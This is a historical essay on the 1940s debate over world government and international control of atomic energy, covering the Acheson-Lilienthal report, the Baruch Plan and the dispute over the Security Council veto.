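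Some scholars have found Morgenthau's position incoherent. According to *Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, Speer accused him of wavering between Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, and the historian Campbell Craig called his ideas about the world state "paradoxical". Morgenthau could consistently hold that a world state was both necessary and unavailable, but the role he gave to diplomacy is a problem. If rivalry between sovereign states is so strong that only a world state can end it, it is hard to see how diplomats serving those states could calm it long enough to build a community.

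Morgenthau gave a partial answer by endorsing the functionalism of David Mitrany, who wanted states to begin with joint agencies for practical tasks and let political unity follow. He grew more enthusiastic about European integration, and by 1960, as Scheuerman notes, he also favoured an international agency with far-reaching authority over nuclear energy and the production of nuclear weapons. Niebuhr had ruled out entrusting the secret of the bomb to a commission in 1945, but in 1946 he mentioned transferring knowledge of it to "some kind of world judicatory". Both men therefore allowed that a specialised body might come before a world community. But an agency that could stop the United States or the Soviet Union from making bombs would have much of a world state's power, so their own argument about community would apply to it too.

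### Civil war and the seized weapons plant

Reves argued that wars between groups stop once they transfer their sovereignty to a larger unit. Herbert Briggs, an American international lawyer, replied in *The Problem of World Government* that renaming war "civil war" would gain nothing. Reves himself was prepared to accept a civil war. Goronwy Rees, reviewing his book in The Spectator, quoted his view that if the Soviet Union refused to join a federation and war followed, "at least let it be civil war". Rees found this an absurd end to a book about how to avoid war. He thought Reves was wrong to blame sovereignty, which he considered a legal fiction, since Monaco was as sovereign as any other state and threatened nobody. Only two of the world's seventy-odd sovereign states threatened peace, in Rees's view, and they did so because of their power.

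Briggs also argued that the soldiers and factories behind a world government's army would have to be in particular places, even if its advocates spoke of the collective might of the world community. Russia's people and industry would still be there after the Russian state had gone, and the people would still think like Russians.

A monopoly of the bomb makes this problem acute, because the weapons plants would stand in some province of the world state. If that province's leaders rebelled and seized the plant inside their borders, the world government would still have the only legal right to make bombs, but it would no longer control all the plants. It could send troops to retake the plant, at the risk that the rebels would finish a weapon first, or it could bomb its own territory. Thomas Schelling examined a similar problem in the early 1960s, when he asked how an international force could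 coerce a large country.

Rebels have taken a federal government's weapons works before. In April 1861 Virginian forces captured the United States armoury at Harpers Ferry. The retreating garrison set fire to it and destroyed thousands of muskets, but much of the machinery survived, and the Confederacy moved it south and made rifles with it. The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 went better. It left Ukraine with well over a thousand strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept control of the means to launch them. There was time to negotiate, and Ukraine had sent the last of the warheads to Russia by 1996 in return for compensation and assurances about its security.

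The Ukrainian case suggests that a world government could reduce the danger by dividing its arsenal among provinces. It could make the explosive material in one province, assemble the weapons in another and keep the launch codes in a third. No single province could then use what it seized, at least not quickly. But a rebellion in any of the three could disable the government's deterrent.

Fox concluded that replacing the threat of international war with the threat of a worldwide civil war would bring very little progress in controlling atomic energy. That goes too far, because both sides in a war between atomic powers have bombs on the first day, whereas rebels in a disarmed province might need a year or more to make one. A world government could therefore make atomic war rarer even if it did not end civil wars.

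The political scientist Kenneth Waltz later gave a stronger version of this objection. Scheuerman records that Waltz warned in 1979 that the prospect of world government would be an invitation to prepare for "world civil war". Waltz reasoned that a central body able to protect strong states from one another would have to be very strong, and the stronger it was, the more reason each state would have to fight for control of it. Splitting up the arsenal would not protect against this, because a faction that captured the government would gain the whole monopoly. According to Scheuerman, Morgenthau never accepted that a world state must lead to civil war.

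### Tyranny and the limits of a limited government

A world government without a community to support it might hold the world together by force. Briggs thought that the advocates had assumed it would be democratic. He estimated that fewer than 500 million of the world's two billion people at the time lived under democratic governments, even counting republics that were democratic only in name. A world parliament elected by population would have no common standards to work from. He foresaw arbitrary rule by a few as the alternative.

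A citizen whom his own state mistreats can usually turn to courts or politicians, but Brown (1946), in *World Law*, saw no easy way to give him similar protection against a world government. Brown was responding to Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, who had told the House of Commons that he would merge its power over war and peace into a directly elected world assembly. Bevin wanted this assembly to make law for people instead of states, with judges and a world police. Brown expected both Americans and Russians to resent world officials who bypassed the local authorities to arrest someone.

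The federalists answered this by proposing that the government's powers be limited. Briggs, replying to the American lawyer Thomas Finletter, objected that the number of powers a government has matters less than who decides their limits. If a world court could rule on what was necessary to stop war, for example, it might decide that the government should license university physics departments. Briggs proposed instead an international government with only the authority that a treaty gave it. That protects the states better, but a state that wants to build a bomb could justify refusing inspection by saying that the inspectors had gone beyond the treaty.

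A constitution would also be a weak limit on a body that had all the atomic bombs. Corbett observed that any group controlling atomic weapons "has in its hands the means of governing the world". He was arguing against leaving control to a small group of great powers outside the United Nations, an arrangement he called a naked dictatorship, but the remark also applies to a world government with narrow legal powers. Because nobody outside the government could resist it, its subjects would depend on divisions within it, such as separate commands or an independent court. Einstein acknowledged the risk and accepted it. People have raised the same fear in the debate over whether a single body should control advanced AI.

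### The Soviet Union and the majority

Soviet leaders feared that a majority of other states would tyrannize them. In the Yale volume, Arnold Wolfers explained that the veto prevented the rest of the world from turning the United Nations into a coalition against them. He thought they had been more suspicious of the campaign for world government than of the American atomic monopoly. Fox gave an example of what majority voting could mean. In April 1945, when the San Francisco conference was considering whether to invite Argentina, the American position defeated the Soviet one by 31 to 4 in an early vote.

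In 1947 the Moscow magazine *New Times* published an open letter in which four leading Soviet scientists made the political case against Einstein. They were the physicists Sergei Vavilov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Abram Ioffe, and the chemists Alexander Frumkin and Nikolai Semyonov. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein had founded with Leo Szilard, printed the letter with Einstein's reply as *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists* (1948).

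The four scientists thought Einstein was sincere but mistaken. They argued that a world government would serve the large capitalist monopolies, which wanted to dominate the world and saw national sovereignty as an obstacle. Einstein had proposed that the people of each country elect their delegates to the UN General Assembly. The scientists replied that elections in capitalist countries and their colonies would not express the will of the people. They said the Soviet Union had fought off foreign intervention and invasion to keep its independence, and they saw no reason to give it up now. They objected especially to Einstein's suggestion that other countries go ahead without the Soviet Union if it refused to join.

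Einstein agreed that the Soviet Union had reason to distrust foreign powers, and he shared much of the scientists' criticism of capitalism. But he found it odd that they opposed anarchy in economic life so firmly and yet defended it between states. He wrote that any government might become a tyranny, but that almost nobody except a few anarchists concluded that people should live without one. He thought that avoiding total destruction had to come before every other aim.

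This is a good answer to someone who values sovereignty for its own sake, but it does not address the problem of being outvoted. A country that expects to lose 31 to 4 on most important questions has reason to prefer the veto, whatever it thinks about anarchy. The founders of a world government could have offered the Soviet Union special protection, such as a rule against using force on it without its consent. But any protection strong enough to reassure the Soviet government would have let it build bombs with impunity. The American government might well have wanted the same protection. Fagley quoted Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who said that the Soviets would not agree to a world state "unless they ruled it", and that neither would the Americans.

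Smaller countries had their own reasons for refusing. Herbert Evatt, the Australian minister for external affairs, said in New York in November 1945 that nations would not give up self-government for a central legislature in which most of them had only a tiny voice. Giving every state an equal vote would help smaller countries, but Luxembourg would then have as much say as China.

Advocates of world government disagreed about how to respond to Soviet refusal to join. In a 1948 letter described in History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR*, Einstein still hoped that the Soviet Union would see advantages in joining and do so voluntarily. Russell had told him in late 1947 that trying to conciliate Russia was useless. Fox thought that a union without the Soviet Union would provoke a rival organisation and make atomic war more likely. He also saw little chance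 of persuading Soviet citizens directly, because their government did not permit organised agitation against its policies.

### Letting the United Nations grow

Several lawyers thought that the United Nations could acquire some of the powers of a government without anyone founding one. Brown wanted to strengthen international law, which he thought already protected individuals more than its defenders admitted. Briggs described how an organisation could gain authority that its members had never formally given it. For example, the Security Council had kept a dispute between the Soviet Union and Iran on its agenda even though both countries had asked it to drop the case. He suggested that special majorities might later pass rules that bound every member without ratification, and that some laws might eventually bind individuals directly. Declaring a world state might then seem a fairly small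 change in practice.

Finletter had already rejected this gradual approach, arguing that no nation could give up its own defences until it had security from another source, so the change had to be made in a single step. His argument is persuasive about the surrender of weapons, but a state can accept inspectors, or a court for some crimes, while it keeps its army. Corbett thought progress of that kind was possible because a technical body could carry out routine inspection without being subject to the veto, so nobody would have to reopen the voting rules.

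Enforcement would still depend on the Security Council. Corbett noted that the United Nations fell short of a world government only because five countries held the veto. Abolishing the veto would remove that gap in law, but he doubted it would make much practical difference. Members would hesitate to act against a great power because doing so would look like the start of a war, and a determined aggressor could play them off against one another. He thought the system would stay weak until people accepted common values, but he wanted to keep it because it might preserve the conditions in which agreement could grow.

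Later events support both Briggs and Corbett. In 2004 the Security Council ordered every state to pass laws against helping terrorists obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No national parliament had to ratify the order, so it was very close to the legislation Briggs had imagined. But all five permanent members supported the order, they keep their own nuclear arsenals, and each can still veto action against itself.

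### Later arguments that a world state is possible

Support for world government declined sharply as the Cold War set in, and for decades few scholars of international relations took the idea seriously. Alexander Wendt revived the question in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He argued that two pressures push states towards a world state. Military technology makes war between states steadily more destructive, and peoples and individuals struggle to be recognised as equals. A system that denies some of them recognition is unstable because they keep fighting for it. Wendt expected a society of states with common rules to develop first, then a world society, then a system of collective security, and finally a world state.

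Wendt's argument reverses part of the community objection. Niebuhr treated the lack of a world community as a fixed obstacle, at least in his own time, whereas Wendt thought conflict would help produce one. His argument also offers an answer to the fear of tyranny. On his account, an empire that ruled by force would not last, because it would deny its subjects recognition. That is somewhat reassuring over centuries, but much less so for anyone living under the empire before it fell, particularly if it had a monopoly of nuclear weapons.

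Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that Wendt had left too little room for choice. Leaders and peoples can learn different lessons from the same danger, and some may prefer to stay separate and take the risk. Wendt's prediction is also hard to disprove, since he could describe any setback as a delay.

Wendt's world state would be looser than the one Einstein wanted. Countries could keep their armies, provided that a common authority could command a collective response to aggression. The authority would have the power of a government if those armies obeyed it, but it would be in the same position as the Security Council if their own countries could call them home.

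Craig, in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), linked the revival of interest in world government to dangers that separate states seemed unable to handle, including nuclear war. Others took those dangers just as seriously but did not want a world state. Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), proposed that states restrain one another through deep arms control, so that no government, national or global, would have large nuclear forces ready to use. This would avoid giving one body the means to rule the world, and it would leave the other states to deal with any country that broke the agreement.

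## The Acheson-Lilienthal plan: an agency that owns the dangerous activities

In January 1946, as the UN General Assembly was setting up its Atomic Energy Commission, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee led by his under secretary, Dean Acheson, to study how to control atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity and development agency, chaired them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only nuclear physicist, and the other three were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. They disagreed so much at first that they expected only to describe alternatives, without recommending any. After seven weeks they all agreed on a plan.

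*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an international agency that would own and run every activity leading directly to a bomb. The agency would have no army and would govern nothing else. No other official proposal of the time came closer to a monopoly of the bomb without a world government. Byrnes published the report in March as a basis for discussion. According to the Arms Control Association's *Going for Baruch*, a significantly amended version became the core of the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June.

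### Why the consultants rejected a ban with inspectors

The consultants began with the idea most people had at the time, which was to outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to check. Truman, Attlee and King had already recognised the difficulty with this. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium, and a government would still have that plutonium after promising not to use it in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues concluded that inspecting national plants offered no prospect of security, and they considered the political and human reasons more important than the technical ones.

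The Acheson-Lilienthal report treated rivalry between countries as the main problem. If countries ran their own reactors, each would lawfully acquire much of what it needed for a bomb, and its neighbours would know this. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start secret work of its own, even if both had signed a ban on atomic weapons in good faith. The ban would add to the temptation, because a state that evaded it might be the only one with the bomb.

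Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting. The consultants pointed out that nobody can look intelligently for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. They cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors if a national government ran it. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

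Finally, they doubted that able scientists would work for an agency that only prohibited and detected things. They compared such an agency to the squads that had enforced Prohibition, and contrasted it with the airlines, which attracted good young people because the business was growing. This is the least persuasive part of the case, since tax offices hire capable auditors. But tax law changes slowly, while the methods of making bomb material were only a few years old, and an agency that could not attract people working on new methods would soon fall behind.

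The consultants still considered inspection vital, but they proposed changing who owned the plants so that inspectors would have less to find out.

### What the agency would own and what it would license

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would run the mines and refineries, keep the stocks of metal, and sell by-products such as vanadium and radium through ordinary trade. Its geologists would search continually for new deposits, so they would need the right to enter any region and to return when they knew more.

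The Authority would also run the plants that turn uranium into bomb material. Separation plants, like those at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, concentrate uranium 235 for bombs, since it makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Large reactors, like those at Hanford in Washington State, turn the much more common uranium 238 into plutonium. These reactors give off a lot of heat, which the Authority would supply to the host country as steam or electricity.

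Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives. The consultants gave it this task because they thought that guards who did not know how bombs might develop would miss the early signs of a new kind. If some material other than uranium or thorium ever became dangerous, they wanted the Authority to be the first to know.

Countries and companies could do everything else, in some cases under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, after some years, build power stations that burned "denatured" fuel. Denatured fuel was uranium 235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope of the same element, so that it still worked in a reactor but was hard to use in a bomb. The Authority would lease them the fuel, and the lease would give its staff the right to enter the reactor building. Staff would visit mainly to give engineering advice,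 but could look around while they were there. The consultants calculated that countries and companies could produce about half of all atomic power, because the dangerous plants that made the fuel would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from a safe reactor.

If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government to let the Authority's staff in. The consultants admitted that this raised many questions. The court in their sketch could only make a request, so it is unclear what would happen if the government refused. Turlington's tribunal, by contrast, could have punished the officials responsible.

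*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also left open how the Authority would answer to governments. Its chapter on organisation suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee federal agencies. That could have brought the veto back into a scheme that was supposed to work without it. The report did not settle how to compensate the owners of uranium deposits, which mines should stay closed when there was too much ore, or who would pay for the Authority at the start.

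### The danger signal

Ownership was supposed to make violations obvious. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out where the ore went. Under the plan, only the Authority could mine it, so any other mine would be illegal, whatever its owner intended. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called the opening of such a mine a "red light" and applied the same rule to building a large reactor or interfering with one of the Authority's.

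A made-up example shows how much this would help. Suppose countries run 100 lawful uranium mines, and two of them secretly supply a bomb programme. Auditors catch a guilty mine 90 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one 10 per cent of the time. On average they will accuse about twelve mines, fewer than two of which are guilty, so an accusation will be right about one time in six. Few governments would risk a war on such evidence. If national mining is illegal, a single photograph of a working national mine is enough to prove a violation.

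The rule would have been less clear in some places than the consultants suggested, because uranium often occurs with other metals. South African gold ores contain it, for example, so a gold company could lawfully pile up waste from which a government might later extract uranium. The Authority would have had to regulate gold mining as well, or accept that some stocks of ore would not trigger a warning.

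The plan also depended on someone detecting illegal mines and plants. The Acheson-Lilienthal report is not quite consistent about how feasible this was. One chapter does not claim that a bomb programme would be too large to conceal, though it says the danger could be reduced. Another says that a programme big enough to be a threat, from mine to bomb, should be impossible to hide. The second statement assumes that the Authority's staff would already be working around the world, which would make hiding one harder. But the United States had just built Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos with more than 100,000 workers, and most Americans learned what the sites were for only after Hiroshima.

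### What would happen if a country seized a plant

A government could also break the rules openly by seizing the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants did not expect the Authority to prevent this. They thought some UN guards might be desirable but would be "little more than a token" against the host country's army.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed to guard against seizure by spreading the plants and stocks among countries. In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, so other countries had to trust American intentions or build their own. The Authority would put similar plants in several countries, choosing sites more for strategic balance than for where people needed the electricity. If one government seized the plants in its territory, its rivals could match it by seizing the plants in theirs.

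If a great power did this, other governments would probably know within hours, since the Authority's foreign staff would be in the plants. The country would not yet have a bomb, because the Authority would keep its stocks of explosive material small and, as far as possible, diluted or denatured. The consultants estimated that the country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence the outcome of a war. In that time the other powers could take over the plants in their own countries and arm themselves, or attack before the first bombs were ready.

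The estimate depended partly on denaturing, and the government soon had to correct the public's impression of how much denaturing could do. In the Department of State's 9 April press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), twelve scientists and engineers from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, explained that denaturing alone could not make a control system safe. A country that first had to build a separation plant would probably need one to three years to remove the denaturant and produce material for a significant number of bombs, but a country with a plant ready would need only months. They advised against relying on denaturing for even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

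This is a serious problem for the plan, because the Authority itself would build separation plants and, to keep the balance between countries, would put them in several. A government that seized one together with a stock of denatured material might be months from a bomb instead of a year or more. The Authority could have reduced the risk by never putting a separation plant and a large stock in the same country, but that would have made the balance harder to achieve.

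The length of the warning also matters less than how much sooner the aggressor would be armed than the other powers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that every power needs twelve months to arm and the others start one month after the seizure, so the aggressor has a lead of one month. If it had secretly trained bomb designers and made all the non-nuclear parts beforehand, it might need only six months, and its lead would be seven. The Authority would be good at detecting mines and reactors, but a workshop that shapes ordinary explosives is much easier to hide.

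Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes, criticises the official thinking of 1946 for assuming that whoever struck first with atomic bombs would win. A country that can protect some of its forces and strike back may deter the attack. This is a good criticism where several countries have bombs. But the plan was meant to produce a world where no country had them, and there the first to rearm would face no atomic retaliation while its lead lasted. The consultants were therefore right to worry about surprise.

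In the earlier calculation of what deters a government, the plan raises *d*, the chance of detection. It also lowers *G*, the gain from making a bomb, because rivals could soon make their own. It does little to raise *r*, the chance that anyone punishes the offender. The consultants wrote that other countries would be able to act "either alone or in concert", but did not oblige any of them to. They promised security against seizures only to the major powers, so a small country with no plant on its territory would have to hope that a larger one would protect it.

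### The technical conditions

The plan depended on favourable facts of physics and geology, above all that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The consultants explained that uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and that thorium was useful only to someone who already had a fair amount of uranium. This still largely holds. They did not expect anyone in the foreseeable future to reproduce on earth the fusion of light atoms that powers the sun, but the United States tested a fusion device in 1952. That device needed a fission bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would have covered it too.

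The plan also needed deposits that geologists could find and watch. The consultants wrote that uranium was fairly abundant and that prospectors would find many new sources, although Nuclear Policy 101 says they believed it was extremely scarce. They thought, however, that rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, which would limit the area to survey. Prospectors soon found workable ore in many more countries, so the Authority would have had a larger and more expensive job than the consultants expected.

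A third condition was that the plants should be large and conspicuous. The Oak Ridge plants were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be true of such plants, though they noted that it was not a law of nature. Engineers in several countries later developed gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity and fit into fairly ordinary buildings. The Authority might have invented the centrifuge plant first and known what to look for, as the consultants intended, but it would still have had to find much smaller plants.

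The plan's weakest technical point was the line between safe and dangerous activities. Licensed power stations counted as safe mainly because of denaturing. The consultants thought that turning the fuel from one station into a few bombs would take two or three years, and that better bomb design was unlikely to make denatured material useful without a major effort. But Nuclear Policy 101 recounts that designers at Los Alamos had already thought of improvements that would make plutonium from ordinary power reactors more usable, and that the United States tested them successfully in the late 1940s.

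The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and wanted the Authority to keep reviewing it. But they did not settle who could change it. They suggested that some changes might need the approval of national governments, others only that of a UN organ, and others only a decision by the Authority. If the Authority found that a type of reactor was dangerous after all, it might have had to take over power stations that a country had come to depend on. But if governments had to approve the change first, the country with the most such reactors would have had the strongest reason to refuse.

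### The transition with America still armed

The plan would have taken years to put into effect, and the United States already had bombs. The consultants insisted that control of raw materials come first. Governments would negotiate most of the remaining schedule, but in its covering letter the Acheson committee expected control to extend next to production plants and finally to explosives. The committee noted that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the plan was proposed or when the agency began work. The United States would have to stop at some stage, but its government would decide when.

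The Soviet Union would therefore have had to let foreign geologists in and give up its uranium while the United States might still be making bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* addressed this mainly from the American side, assuring readers that if the effort collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". Soviet readers could see that this would leave them at a disadvantage, and their government instead proposed banning the bomb before setting up any system of control.

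The consultants argued that the schedule would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether it worked. That is true once the Authority is fully established, but it is little help to a government deciding whether to enter the transition, since that government cannot know that the other side will complete it.

The plan also released information in stages. The United States would reveal enough theory for the UN talks, then more when the Authority began work, and how to build the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Soviet Union was already secretly building a bomb with information its spies had obtained from Los Alamos. The Americans therefore had fewer secrets to protect than they believed, and less time to persuade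 the Soviet Union to stop.

### A world government in one field

Two months after the report appeared, Oppenheimer told the public what he thought it implied, in a speech printed in *Chemical and Engineering News* as *Atomic Explosives* (1946). He agreed with the advocates of world government that permanent peace required one, and that international control was incompatible with absolute national sovereignty, but he doubted that a full world government was possible immediately. He said the plan proposed "a world government" for atomic energy alone, with international law and no legal veto in that field. He thought sovereign states could reach this arrangement only through conquest or by giving up part of their sovereignty, as much as the Authority needed and no more.

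Unlike Russell and Einstein, he did not want the international body to have bombs. He argued that bombs were useless for police work because they would kill the innocent along with the guilty, and that a stock of finished bombs would tempt a country to seize it for an almost immediate military advantage. The Authority would study bombs but not make them, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff's problem of where to keep an international stockpile would not arise, although the Authority's plants would still need sites.

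Oppenheimer also answered the objection that no world community existed to support a government. He thought the Authority could earn support by doing useful work, and doubted that the United States would have had a federal government if its people had not cared about the functions that the states could not manage alone. He thought that once countries had committed to such an authority in one field, they could extend the commitment to others. His reasoning resembles Mitrany's functionalism.

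His description of the Authority as a government was generous, though, since it would mostly have dealt with states rather than individuals. The consultants wanted to deny dangerous work to citizens as well as states, but they expected the Authority to license national governments to avoid dealing with private groups. They gave it no police and no power to try anyone. Oppenheimer also admitted that any country could refuse to ratify the charter, or withdraw later, and that the Authority would then cease to exist. Each country would therefore have had a kind of veto, whatever the charter said about voting.

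By January 1948, the UN talks had produced almost nothing, and Oppenheimer (1948) was much less hopeful in *International Control of Atomic Energy*. He considered Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation, but he also criticised the United States for asking for trust in atomic matters while its policy elsewhere assumed conflict. He said its wish to remain the only country with the bomb stood "in bleak contradiction" to its own proposals. He thought the heads of government should have discussed the matter before it went to the United Nations, though he saw little evidence that an earlier or more generous offer would have succeeded.

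Oppenheimer also weakened his own argument about useful work by acknowledging that atomic power, which was years or decades away, could not honestly appeal to people who were hungry and homeless after the war. Only scientists had been eager to cooperate. He described American enforcement policy as conservative because it relied on collective security, or joint action by the other states, to protect those that kept the agreement. He still rejected a simple ban with modest inspection because he thought it would bring neither security nor better relations.

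Writers disagree about how far Oppenheimer believed in world government. A 2023 opinion piece in Common Dreams counts him among its leading proponents. But Baratta (2024), in *Oppenheimer on Ending the Nuclear Arms Race*, an essay also published by the Global Governance Forum, argues that he wanted sovereign powers over atomic energy only and never supported a world state. In Baratta's account, Oppenheimer thought the Authority could work without immediate reform of the UN Charter, and Baratta thinks he framed his case in terms compatible with official American policy. Baratta's reading fits the 1946 speech better, since Oppenheimer praised world government as an aim there and then explained why he was proposing something smaller.

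Baratta also describes an argument about enforcement in May 1946. Baruch, who was preparing to present the American plan, objected that the consultants had designed only an early warning system, and he wanted a way to punish violators. Acheson replied that to go further, countries could either all promise by treaty to fight a violator, which he thought meant little, or form a world government, which he thought meant nothing at all. He thought a government needed the acceptance of about 95 per cent of its people and stopped working if 20 per cent refused to go along.

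Baruch identified what the Authority lacked, but he gave the plan too little credit, because it deals with one of the two complaints that critics made about alliances. Governments would find it much harder to quietly withhold resources from the Authority than from the Congress that Hamilton described. The Authority would hold the mines, the plants and the expertise itself, and a government could take them back only in full view of its rivals.

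The other complaint was that nobody could compel a great power, and the plan only postpones that problem until a seizure happens. After that, the Authority would depend on its members as completely as the Security Council does. The delay would be valuable if it gave the other powers a year to respond and all the powers started from about the same point. But to get it, the United States would have had to give up its lead, and the Soviet Union would have had to give up its chance to catch up while the Americans were still armed.

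## The Baruch Plan and the dispute over the veto, 1946 to 1948

In March 1946 President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Truman needed someone Congress would trust with the bomb. According to Wu, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee offered to confirm Baruch without a hearing once he promised in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and insisted on adding penalties for violators.

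Baruch first wanted to propose that every country give up all its weapons. Byrnes, the secretary of state, called this a serious mistake, and a senator told Baruch to stick to his own job. Wu suggests that Baruch may have made the atomic plan as strict as he could to make up for dropping the broader proposal. Acheson's committee and its consultants unanimously opposed his demand for penalties, which they considered politically unworkable at the time. Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, the heads of the army and navy, also doubted that penalties would be effective or acceptable. Truman approved the penalties despite these objections.

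### Punishment without a veto

Baruch presented his plan to the Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Atomic Development Authority, which would run the dangerous plants and license the rest, but he asked for "managerial control or ownership" where the consultants had wanted ownership. He also promised to interfere as little as possible with private and state business. His main addition was a list of offences for which the treaty would fix penalties in advance:

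1. illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb
2. illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
5. setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one

Only the first of these violations requires a bomb. A government could commit the fourth by turning the Authority's engineers away at a factory gate. Baruch wanted the penalties for all five to be as immediate and certain as possible, and he said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He opposed the veto because he expected a year's warning at most after the seizure of a plant, and he thought long discussions in the Security Council would use it up.

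Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to accept what the United States had refused a year earlier. Wu recounts that American experts had looked for a way to let the Security Council override a permanent member, but the administration would not allow anyone to order American forces into action without its consent. Baruch limited his demand to atomic energy, and his delegation argued that the great powers would waive the veto voluntarily by signing the treaty.

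The waiver would have applied equally to every permanent member, but it would have disadvantaged the Soviet Union more than the United States. Without a veto, a country would have needed four allies on the Council to block a decision. The United States could expect to find them, but the Soviet Union had only one dependable ally there, Poland.

Baruch also proposed to punish individuals on the principles of the Nuremberg trial, where the four main Allied powers were then trying the surviving Nazi leaders. He did not explain who would arrest an offender. An American memorandum in July left serious violations to the Security Council but noted that the UN Charter allowed states to defend themselves against armed attack. It suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some preparations for an atomic attack. States could then have gone to war over a secret bomb plant without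 waiting for the Council.

### An arrest in Moscow or St. Louis

Later in June, Thomas Finletter, Edward Shils and Harold Urey discussed the plan on the University of Chicago's radio discussion programme. The printed transcript, *The United Nations and the Bomb* (Finletter, Shils and Urey, 1946), works through a single case of enforcement. Finletter was the lawyer who rejected a gradual approach to world government, Shils was a sociologist, and Urey was a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had worked on the bomb project.

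Finletter asked listeners to suppose that someone in a Russian or American city was illegally making atomic weapons. If the veto still applied, the offender's government could stop the United Nations from acting, so Finletter considered abolishing the veto essential. Urey then supposed that there was no veto and the United Nations had ordered action, but the country had put its army in the way. The UN force would have to fight the Red Army, or the American army, navy and air force, to reach one man. Shils observed that abolishing the veto to avoid war would create a war.

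Finletter thought that Baruch had brought in the Nuremberg principle to avoid this. The United Nations would need the power and the right to arrest individual offenders, whether in Moscow or in St. Louis. But Finletter accepted that a right of arrest was useless against a large national army, and he concluded that national armies had to be abolished too. He found support in a passage of Baruch's speech about the need for a guarantee against other weapons and "against war itself", and he read the plan as providing for general disarmament and a limited world government. Urey had hoped to start with the bomb and get rid of warships and military aircraft later, but under Finletter's questioning he agreed that all of them would have to be eliminated at the same time.

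Like Oppenheimer, Urey thought atomic bombs were useless for police work. He argued that if the United Nations bypassed a country's army and attacked its cities, the whole country would unite against the United Nations. He said he would not try to police Chicago by placing sixteen-inch guns around the city in case a gangster murdered someone.

The Nuremberg precedent supports the panel's worry about armies. The Allies could try the German leaders because they had destroyed the German army and occupied the country. In peacetime, an international court could probably try a company director who had hidden uranium from his government, since that government might be glad to hand him over. But it could hardly try a minister for ordering a secret bomb programme if his government was still in power.

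Finletter also read more into the plan than Baruch had put there. Byrnes had ruled out general disarmament, and Baruch had told the Commission that he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy. Finletter admitted that the proposals left much room for interpretation. As submitted, they would have removed the veto and left the armies in place, the combination Shils had warned about.

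This vagueness helped the plan at home. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Debate on World Government or Discussion of Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reported that both supporters and opponents of world government backed it. Baratta took up the question in his 1985 article *Was the Baruch Plan a Proposal of World Government?* In a later essay, he describes Oppenheimer briefing Baruch on what an effective plan would require. Oppenheimer told Baruch that nobody could prevent war unless international law applied to the citizens of nations, as federal law applies to the citizens of American states.

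Baruch's proposal to punish individuals was a step in this direction. The Authority would also have been supranational, because it could have run plants and refused licences without the consent of each state concerned. But Baruch gave the Authority no police or other forces of its own.

### What removing the veto would have changed

General Andrew McNaughton, the Canadian delegate, raised the panel's objection inside the Commission in December 1946. He said that military sanctions against a great power would mean "a condition of absolute war", whether it resisted by force or by veto. Shils quotes and develops this warning in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948). He argued that if the danger signals worked, states that felt threatened by a serious violation would fight in self-defence whatever the Council decided. If the Council could act by majority and a strong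 violator refused to stop, there would still be a war, and Shils thought that fighting it under UN authority was a meagre advantage. He also doubted that a majority would act automatically, because the violator could bargain with or threaten undecided members.

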